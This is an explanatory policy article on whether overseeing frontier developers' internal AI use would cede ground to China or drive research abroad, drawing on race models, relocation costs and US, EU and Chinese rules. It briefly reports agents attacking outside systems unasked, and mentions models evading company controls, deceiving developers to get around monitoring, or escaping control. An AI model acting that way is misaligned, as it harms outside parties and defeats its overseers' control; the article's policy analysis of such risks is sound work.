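# Would Regulating In-House Frontier AI Use Help China or Drive Research Abroad? The Objections and the Evidence

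## What in-house AI use is and the two objections to regulating it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In-house use, sometimes called internal deployment, is a developer's use of its own model within the company, including for research on later models. It often begins before the model goes on sale. Proposals to oversee this use have met two objections in the United States. One is that oversight would slow American developers while Chinese and other rivals caught up. The other is that developers would move the research to countries with weaker rules.

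Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in July. In April, its engineers connect the model to the company's code and computing clusters, and they use it for the three months before release to help develop the next model. The model writes software to filter the next model's training data. It also starts small training runs overnight to compare two learning methods, and in the morning it returns a table of results with a suggestion for what to try next. The engineers adopt some suggestions and discard others.

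The example is invented, but work of this kind is now routine at Anthropic. By June 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Volume of code is a poor measure of research progress, though. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the change, according to WPXI's *Anthropic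 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A model's research uplift is the factor by which access to it speeds up a developer's research. METR's estimate does not cleanly measure uplift, because other things at the company changed in the same year. Anthropic also withheld much of the evidence from publication for commercial reasons, according to the trade outlet Diario TI.

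Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sorts such work into stages. At the start, people design the experiments and AI helps. Later, AI does most of the work under human supervision. He places the industry at this stage today. At the end, a model designs, trains and tests its successor with no person involved, which people in the field call full recursive self-improvement.

A rule that applies only from the day of release does not cover any of this, or accidents that happen earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives as one of his two reasons for slowing down an incident during pre-release testing in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

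### How heavy oversight can be

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the outline of a possible federal law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would bind only frontier companies and would rest on five principles: risk assessment by the companies, testing and auditing by outsiders, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and "pacing", which ties further gains in capability to gains in safety. Amodei is not a neutral party. Anthropic had joined the Nasdaq eleven days earlier, and critics have long accused it of regulatory capture, in which a market leader writes its industry's rules to hold off competitors, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. The outline is still useful here because it covers nearly the whole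 range of oversight proposed for in-house use, and most of its measures are among the more demanding.

The lightest kind of oversight requires developers to assess risk, disclose practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they need nobody's approval before using a model. Under Amodei's first principle, which is of this kind, companies would assess alignment (how far a model's behaviour accords with human intent), monitoring and security each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they would report serious incidents. Research can continue while someone writes the assessment. The common complaint about light oversight is that it does too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, supports the requirement but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not game.

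Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and records. Amodei's September essay proposes that they check whether a company keeps to its stated safety practices and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the bank's employees. The evaluators can observe much of the developer's work but do not stop any of it. They take up staff time and expose trade secrets, and Mowshowitz reports that companies which promised full access have withheld some of it to protect their intellectual property.

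A waiting period would slow developers by barring them, for a fixed time after training a model, from using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, but the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company alone decides which work counts as safety research. If the exemption in a legally required wait were interpreted broadly, the wait would burden developers little but would also have little effect.

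The strictest form of regulation is blocking power, which lets a public authority stop a training run, an in-house use or a release. Two of Amodei's principles include it. Under his testing and auditing principle, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block releases, training runs or internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk. Under his pacing principle, an agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model beyond one without matching gains in safety and security. Diario TI points out that Amodei's essay proposes no values for these thresholds, so nobody can yet say how often they would restrict companies.

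A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### The competitive-disadvantage objection

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Oversight of in-house use really does slow the regulated developer, after everything the developer can do to make up the time.
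2. Its rivals abroad do not slow down by as much.
3. The developer's lead is small enough for the lost time to matter.

If all three premises hold, oversight lets less regulated rivals catch up or pull ahead. The conclusion that in-house use should not be regulated also requires judging that this loss of position would do more harm than the oversight would prevent. People who accept all three premises can still disagree about that.

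Objectors have a better case against rules on in-house use than against most rules on products. A late start on AI-assisted research delays the next model and those after it, because each model helps to build its successor, whereas a late product release costs a company revenue. The more a new model speeds up research, the more its developer loses by not being able to use it. Supporters of a waiting period can hardly dismiss this objection, since a large speedup is also their reason for wanting one.

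Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have reason to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the statement shows that Anthropic thought a slowdown was possible, but not how large it would be. A developer that has to wait before using a new model also still has its previous model and its engineers, so it loses only the extra help that the new model would have given.

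Anthropic has conceded that it matters whether rivals would keep their pace when one developer slows down. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the company concluded in its June report that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. An American rival would keep its pace if one company slowed down alone, but a federal law would bind both. Whether a Chinese rival would do so depends partly on what China requires of its own developers and partly on drafting, which is the progress a trailing developer makes by learning from a leader's outputs, its published ideas and the methods it has shown to work. A follower that depends heavily on drafting slows down when the leader does.

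The US lead is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI. A 90-day wait is a quarter of a twelve-month lead and half of a six-month one, and it would recur with each significantly more capable model. A single wait would reduce the lead by at most 90 days, and only if the developer's research stopped completely during that time. Even so, the possible loss is large enough to explain why people take the objection seriously.

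Amodei supports domestic regulation but rejects a halt to AI development, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He accepts that any slowdown must leave the United States ahead of China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. He would therefore combine domestic regulation with measures to slow China: export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on Chinese remote access to data centres, stronger security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and action against distillation (the training of one model on another's outputs). The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying that this would give "the best of both worlds". His plan depends on how well the controls work. Opponents could also reply that, if the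 controls work, the United States could adopt them without the domestic rules and be even further ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, so he finds the China worry manageable and the case for caution stronger. Both men share their opponents' premises but disagree with them about quantities, such as the size of the American lead.

### The offshoring objection

This argument concerns where the work happens:

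1. Oversight costs the developer more than moving would.
2. Some other jurisdiction has weaker rules and also the computing power, electricity and skilled staff that frontier research requires.
3. The rule stops applying to the work once the work has moved.

A developer that moves for this reason engages in regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how it does something so that a less demanding rule applies. It could rent a data centre abroad for the restricted experiments, or open a research office there, and keep everything else at home, including its headquarters. Partial moves are cheaper than a full relocation, so a fairly modest regulatory burden might justify one. They are also harder to see from outside, so a government might not learn of them for some time.

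A developer that moves its in-house AI use abroad needs computing power there, but not customers. This gives it more countries to choose from, though governments can limit the choice by controlling chips. Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote access to chips led the chipmaker Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia. Whether such rules would also stop an American developer from using its own hardware there is a separate legal question.

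The last premise depends on how legislators write the rule. Developers could avoid a rule on domestic computing facilities by computing abroad, but a rule that covers the company itself would be harder to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, as American law often does in finance and insurance. Their reasons concern how quickly definitions of a dangerous model go out of date, but such a statute could also reach a company's research abroad if legislators wrote it to do so and the company kept enough of a presence at home for courts to enforce it.

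A company that wants to sell in a country must obey that country's product rules wherever its laboratories are. Rules on in-house use lack this reach because internal research involves no sale. A government could make the eventual sale of a model conditional on how the developer built it, but it would then need evidence of what happened in a foreign laboratory months earlier.

### Who makes these objections, and about what

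The politicians who warn most prominently against AI regulation have mostly spoken about regulation in general. President Donald Trump justified his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws by citing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that in September 2026, after Amodei's first essay, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued at a May 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, and that European-style rules would get in the way. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president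 Greg Brockman, opposes policies that it believes would stifle innovation or let China gain superiority in AI.

The offshoring objection comes more often from companies, sometimes as a prediction and sometimes as a threat. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a California safety bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, directly raises the China argument against Amodei's speed limit. It mocks the idea that China would adopt such a limit too, but does not estimate how much harm the limit would do. The critic it quotes at most length, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, worries instead that nobody would check the regulator and that established companies would write the rules to shut out newcomers. Those may be good reasons to oppose the law, but they have no bearing on whether China gains.

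Only some of these speakers' assumptions apply to regulating in-house use. The size of the US lead is the same whatever a legislature regulates. The claim that China will not match American restraint carries over only in part, because a government can be stricter about products than about laboratories, or the reverse. The claim that regulation would cause a real slowdown does not carry over. Vance and Cruz had in mind burdens such as European product rules, which reveal very little about how much a developer would be slowed by a 90-day wait or a risk assessment for a model that no customer can yet use. That effect has to be measured separately. Similarly, the offshoring objection has to be assessed for in-house rules specifically, because the difficulty of avoiding a rule by moving abroad and the rule's legal reach both depend on what it covers.

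Both objections depend just as much on how heavy the rule is. A regulator with blocking power can hold up a training run for months, with no fixed limit, and a developer has to plan for that even if it never happens. Such a power could plausibly cause a real slowdown and give developers good reason to move abroad. A duty to write a risk assessment and report incidents lets the research continue. To make either argument against that duty, an objector would have to show that the paperwork takes up scarce researchers' time or that disclosure gives rivals useful secrets. So both objections could succeed against blocking power and fail against light oversight, with requirements for evaluators and waiting periods somewhere in between.

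Objectors can reply that light rules may become stricter. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei himself wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A company deciding where to build its next laboratory will reasonably consider what the rules will be in five years. But the objection then depends on a forecast of what legislatures will do, which needs its own evidence.

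## Models of races and of relocation

How much harm or good oversight does depends partly on how rivals and developers respond to it. Researchers can work out those responses from stated assumptions using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and several groups have applied it to AI races. Relocation is simpler to model, because a company considering a move is comparing two sums of money.

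### A race in which caution costs speed

Most of the later models build on one from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

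A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

If every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on its capability lead over the runner-up, Δ, and the enmity between teams, e. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e, or to complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The leader is therefore more careful when its lead is larger or enmity is lower.

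In a hypothetical example, an American developer has a capability of 1.0, a Chinese rival has 0.6, and enmity is 0.8. The capability gap is 0.4, so the American developer wins with a safety level of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its safety to just under 0.1, which would be worth about 0.1 to it. Letting the American developer win is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking.

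In the model, more teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where µ is the importance of capability relative to safety, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces their risk to zero.

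Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When µ is 3, so that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, teams that know neither capability run no risk. The risk is about 15% if each team knows only its own capability and about 30% if each knows both. Knowing both is riskier because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners however capable it is, whereas a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and weak teams rarely win.

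### Adding a rule to the race

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but a small extension can add one. A rule might slow a team down without making its AI any safer, as a waiting period would if the developer sat idle. This amounts to a cut in the team's capability. Or a rule might set a minimum level of safety. The table applies both kinds of rule to the invented example above.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
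|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | 0.50 | 50% |
| American developer slowed by 0.2 | American | 0.25 | 75% |
| Chinese rival slowed by 0.2 | American | 0.75 | 25% |
| Both slowed by 0.2 | American | 0.50 | 50% |
| Minimum safety of 0.7, American only | Chinese | 0.30 | 70% |
| Complete safety, American only | Chinese | 0.60 | 40% |
| Minimum safety of 0.3, both | American | 0.70 | 30% |

The second row is a stronger version of the competitive-disadvantage objection than most politicians give. The American developer still wins, but it drops half of its remaining precautions because the rival is closer behind. A minimum safety level of 0.7 for the American developer alone is nearly as bad, because it lets the rival win with a safety level just under 0.3, which the rival prefers to losing.

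Very strict one-sided rules, by contrast, reduce the chance of disaster below the unregulated level. If the American developer must be completely safe, the rival can win without hurrying. With these numbers, any safety minimum above 0.9 makes disaster less likely than no regulation would. Someone who cared only about avoiding disaster might accept this, but Amodei could not, because he wants the United States to stay ahead.

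A rule on the leader does no harm if the lead is long enough. With a gap of 1.0 instead of 0.4, the American developer would choose complete safety, and it could lose 0.2 of its lead before it had any reason to choose less. Slowing the rival also helps, which is the reasoning behind Amodei's proposal to pair domestic rules with export controls. The shared minimum in the last row works because the rival can no longer threaten to win with a safety level of 0.1. The minimum of 0.3 does not bind the leader, so all the benefit comes from the limit on the rival, over whom an American legislature has the least authority.

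These results inherit the model's assumption that every precaution costs speed. A precaution that made research more reliable would not fit into it.

### Luck, accidents along the way and developers who imitate each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part. In its model of two states, a number m, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead in score improves the odds of winning. The harm a rule does to a state's chances therefore depends on m. Suppose two states are level and a rule then lowers one state's score by 0.1, with both states' safety held fixed. That state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 47.5% if m is 1, to 35% if m is 6 and to 5% if m is 30.

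Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when a technology is an improved version of an existing one. If they are right, the competitive-disadvantage objection is stronger if AI progress now comes from applying known methods than if it depends on new ideas.

Luck also changes the result about information. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and less dangerous below it. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less when they are far apart and race harder when they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had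 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The case was chosen to illustrate the model, so the match is weak evidence for it. For light oversight, the effect depends on who receives the disclosures, because a rival cannot learn how close it is from test results that stay within an agency.

Another extension, which matters a good deal for in-house use, also counts the eventual loser's precautions, since accidents can happen during development. When winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, each has less reason to be careful because it bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. With an enmity of 0.9, states that do not know their capabilities choose a safety level 55% as high as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless they were choosing complete safety anyway). A domestic minimum would stop the regulated developer from cutting back, and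 its extra care would reduce the total risk even if it lost. The table above leaves out that benefit, so it overstates the case against one-sided rules wherever in-house accidents are a large part of the danger.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state uses a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from unsafe use unless it catches up with the leader. A rule that slowed the leader enough for the laggard to catch up would remove that restraint. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones. In that model, slowing the leader in a bitter race could reduce the risk, contrary to the second row of the table.

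*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines regulation itself. In its model, a population of developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their gains, and they work at normal speed. Unsafe developers work v times as fast but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains.

If the prize for finishing is large and near, only the prize matters much. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > v(1 − p), that is, if p > 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, so safety spreads through the population only when the risk is higher still, above 1 − 1/(3v). For developers who gain 50% in speed by skipping precautions (v = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

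- Below 33%, unsafe development pays best for the group, and a rule that stopped it would do harm.
- From 33% to 78%, everyone would be better off if everyone were safe, but imitation leads them all to be unsafe. This is where regulation helps.
- Above 78%, developers are safe without being told to be.

With more than two developers in a race, the middle range grows and the top range disappears. Han and colleagues find that if the prize is far off, regulators should instead encourage risk-taking under some conditions.

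The result for the lowest range supports the objectors less than it seems to, because "harm" there means lower average gains for the developers. The model does not count bystanders whom an accident might hurt, and protecting them is the main reason people propose overseeing in-house use. The model also does not include two jurisdictions. It can show when a rule that reaches every developer would help them all, which is relevant to a federal law on American companies, but it is of little use for judging a rule that leaves out foreign developers.

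### When moving pays

A developer gains by moving if

Σ Sₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ > M + Σ Lₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

where the sums run over the years t that the company plans for. Sₜ is the compliance cost that it escapes in year t, after subtracting the cost of any rules that still apply to it. M is the one-off cost of moving, and Lₜ is the continuing yearly loss from having less talent, computing power, capital and market access in the new place. The discount rate r makes later amounts count for less.

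All figures in this example are invented. A developer plans for five years at a discount rate of 10%, so $1 a year for five years is worth $3.79 today. Moving all of its research abroad would cost $3 billion upfront and $1.5 billion a year afterwards, a present value of $8.7 billion. Moving only the restricted experiments would cost $0.5 billion upfront and $0.4 billion a year afterwards, a present value of $2.0 billion. A light rule costs the developer $50 million a year in assessments and reports. A heavy rule costs it $3 billion a year, mostly in lost research time.

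| Rule | Discounted saving | Full move ($8.7bn) | Partial move ($2.0bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, all of it escapable | $0.2bn | Stay | Stay |
| Heavy, all of it escapable | $11.4bn | Move | Move |
| Heavy, 40% escapable | $4.5bn | Stay | Move |
| Heavy, none of it escapable | $0 | Stay | Stay |

A full move pays off once it lets the developer avoid about $2.3 billion a year in regulatory costs, and a partial move once it avoids about $530 million. The light rule would have to be ten times as expensive to drive even a few experiments abroad. The last two rows show how much the decision to move depends on how far the rule still applies to the company abroad.

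The same calculation can include objectors' fear that light rules will become heavy ones. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the light rule will turn into the heavy one almost at once, its expected saving from the partial move rises to $640 million a year, or $2.4 billion in today's money, and the move becomes worthwhile. But the developer could also wait, because it can't recover the $0.5 billion once spent, and keeping the option to move later costs little. A sensible company would move early only if moving later were likely to be harder.

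For in-house research, the market-access part of L is close to zero because research doesn't need customers nearby. Computing power and staff matter more, and they can raise or lower L. Cheap electricity abroad might make L negative. The developer might then leave even without regulation, and people would wrongly blame any rule in force at the time.

### An activity with no customers to lose

Theories of regulatory competition make different predictions about how governments and companies will respond. In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules to attract or keep companies, each expecting the others to do the same, until the rules are weaker than they would have chosen together. This requires companies that can move, several governments that want them, and harms that fall partly on other countries. In-house AI research meets the last requirement, since the host country would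 get the investment while an escaped model or a cyberattack could do damage anywhere. The number of possible hosts is less certain, because few places have enough computing power. The race can also start before any company moves, because governments cannot see a company's true moving costs and the company has an incentive to understate them.

By contrast, the Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to innovate, and that the innovations can repay some or all of the cost of complying. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued for it in 1995. Economists have long questioned the stronger claim, that innovations can repay the full cost, by asking why companies would need a rule to find profitable innovations. One answer is that busy managers overlook them.

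None of this depends on customers, so it could apply to in-house use. A developer that had to monitor its AI agents might discover that they were corrupting its experiments, and so save more research time than the monitoring took. Such savings are plausible for risk assessments and monitoring but much less plausible for a waiting period, because a developer can't innovate its way to a shorter 90-day wait, although it might spend the time on the safety work that Amodei's proposal exempts.

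Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way in which companies outside the European Union adopt its rules worldwide. She gives five conditions:

- The regulator controls access to a large market.
- It has the capacity to make and enforce rules.
- It chooses strict standards.
- The rules concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
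- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to keep different standards for different markets.

In-house use fails the first and fourth of these conditions almost by definition, because there is no sale to forbid and research can move abroad, whereas 450 million European consumers cannot. The theory therefore gives little reassurance to a government that regulates only activity inside its country's laboratories.

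A government can recover the leverage of its market by making the sale of a model conditional on how the developer built it, provided it can get the evidence to enforce that rule. The last condition then holds unusually well, because a company can make one car for Europe and another for Texas, but a model has a single training history. If the developer used the model's predecessor in a forbidden way, every copy has that history, wherever the developer sells it.

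The race to the bottom fits in-house research best if companies can move that research. The Porter hypothesis might apply to the lighter rules, and the Brussels effect applies only where legislators tie in-house conduct to a later sale.

### Abiri's reply to the race argument

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* against the view that countries should "win first, tidy up later". He rejects three premises that he thinks this view depends on: that a burst of fast, unregulated development produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and that getting ahead brings more security than lightly governed AI takes away.

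Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence that leads do not last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. He attributes this to cheaper training, open publication of models and researchers who change employers. He argues that if rivals catch up within months anyway, a country that gives up safety for speed accepts permanent risks for a temporary gain.

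These figures are old by the standards of the field, and Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months suggests a longer lead. But even if Abiri is right about how fast leads disappear, it is not clear that this helps his argument, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, slowing the leader is dangerous precisely when the lead is short. His explanation is more useful to defenders of oversight than his numbers are, since a rival that drafts through open models and departing researchers would slow down along with the leader. He also concedes that racing might be rational if even a year's superiority were decisive, as many people who worry about AI building its own successors believe it would be.

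Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker for in-house use. Median review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months after 2012, but approval was required in both periods. Developers need no approval for in-house use today, so any approval step would add time. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40%, but again relative to the usual approval process. Abiri also mentions a game-theoretic study by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, in which strict rules can be best when foreign competition is strong. They measure consumer welfare, however, and in-house research has no consumers.

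Abiri has a better point about China. Its rules delayed the public release of Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by about six months, so the picture of an unregulated rival is wrong. But this delay does not show that Baidu's researchers had to stop using the model. Abiri admits that bad rules can be expensive, and puts the cost of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms to American banks at more than $50 billion a year. He reasonably concludes that how governments regulate matters more than whether they do, but this does not settle whether any particular rule is good.

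His article devotes the most space to the third premise, and much of that discussion concerns public products. Labeling synthetic images and auditing social media feeds would not affect a model that only a company's engineers can use. His long-term arguments about systems that resist control apply to in-house use. They rest partly on laboratory experiments and partly on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, which can illustrate how a disaster might unfold but is not evidence of how likely one is.

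Abiri concludes that the only way to win the race is not to play. If his second premise is right, and good rules barely slow a country down, it can follow this advice alone. If the rules do slow it down, the advice works only when the rival follows it too, as in the last row of the race table. His article is a good answer to politicians who oppose all regulation of AI, but a defender of the 90-day wait would still have to make most of the case for it.

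### What the models can settle without data

A model can expose a bad inference even when its inputs have not been measured. The existence of a race does not imply that every rule on the leader is dangerous, nor does a heavy compliance cost imply that the company will leave. Models also show which quantities matter. For a race, these are the size of the lead, the delay a rule actually causes, the rival's response and how decisive the race is. For relocation, they are the costs a company would escape by moving and the cost of the move itself.

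These models cannot establish whether a particular rule is harmful, because the answer can depend on the level of enmity, which is unknown. In the example of the American developer with a lead of 0.4, suppose a rule reduces the lead to 0.3. If enmity is 0.3, the developer chooses complete safety before and after the rule, so the rule adds no risk. If enmity is 0.8, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 62.5%. Enmity has no natural unit, and no survey or experiment has put a value on it for Washington and Beijing. Leads, delays and moving costs are easier to measure, and evidence can narrow disagreements about them.

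## What US, EU and Chinese rules require of in-house AI work

How much a rule delays a developer depends first on what the rule requires. No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get government permission before using a new model in-house. China's research-ethics rules require approval for some projects, though usually from the company's own committee.

The United States has no federal statute on in-house AI work. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a related law, SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would replace much of all three state laws. The European Union covers the largest models through its AI Act and a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. China has no general AI statute and relies on measures from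 several ministries.

| Rule | Who is covered | Duty on in-house use? | Reports to government | Who may inspect | Who may stop in-house use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500m revenue | Yes | Risk summary every three months; incidents within 15 days | No one | No one | $1m per violation |
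| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, if the model has a link to New York | Yes | Same summary; incidents within 72 hours | No independent verifier | No specific power | $1m, then $3m for repeats |
| FRONTIER Act (pending, July 2026 text) | Same size of model; heavier tiers from $1bn and $10bn of AI spending | Yes | Same summary; incidents within 72 hours | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Secretary of Commerce | $1m per violation per day; $10m for defying an emergency order |
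| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; heaviest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Partly | Model report at release; serious incidents | European Commission | No clear power; the Commission can take a model off the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Services offered to the mainland public | No | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace regulator and other agencies | No one under these measures | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
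| China's research-ethics measures | Institutions doing ethically sensitive research | Yes, for some projects | Registration of committees and listed projects | Ministries and local authorities | The institution's ethics committee; authorities | Sanctions under other laws |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. This excludes in-house use, but separate clauses cover it. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risks of in-house use itself, including the chance that a model gets around the company's controls.

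Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

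Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks from in-house use. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and they are exempt from California's public records law, so rivals would learn little from them unless they were leaked or stolen.

The hypothetical developer that releases its model in July could still start using it in-house in April without telling anyone beforehand. It would have to follow its own framework and would normally send the state a summary of its assessment within three months. Its public report on the model would be due in July, and nothing in the law would interrupt its research.

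Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even when nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cites would probably not be reportable unless it met this deception test.

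SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a laboratory or stop the use of a model. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. The law can still restrict research indirectly, because a company is liable if it breaks its own framework. If a company promised in its framework not to use a new model to train its successor until certain tests were complete, the state could enforce that promise. But the company could withdraw the promise if it published the new version of the framework and a justification within 30 days.

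Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause harm, and removed a provision on risk assessments for models in internal use. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The new protections in the final law cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. An engineer who only works with the model must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

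New York's rules, like California's, became lighter before they took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The easing in both states is some evidence against the fear that light rules grow heavier, but changes made before a law takes effect are a poor guide to what legislatures do later.

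The remaining differences make New York somewhat stricter. The law firm Davis Polk says developers get 72 hours to report an incident. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the burden could grow without another vote. Large developers must also register with the department. Hochul's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

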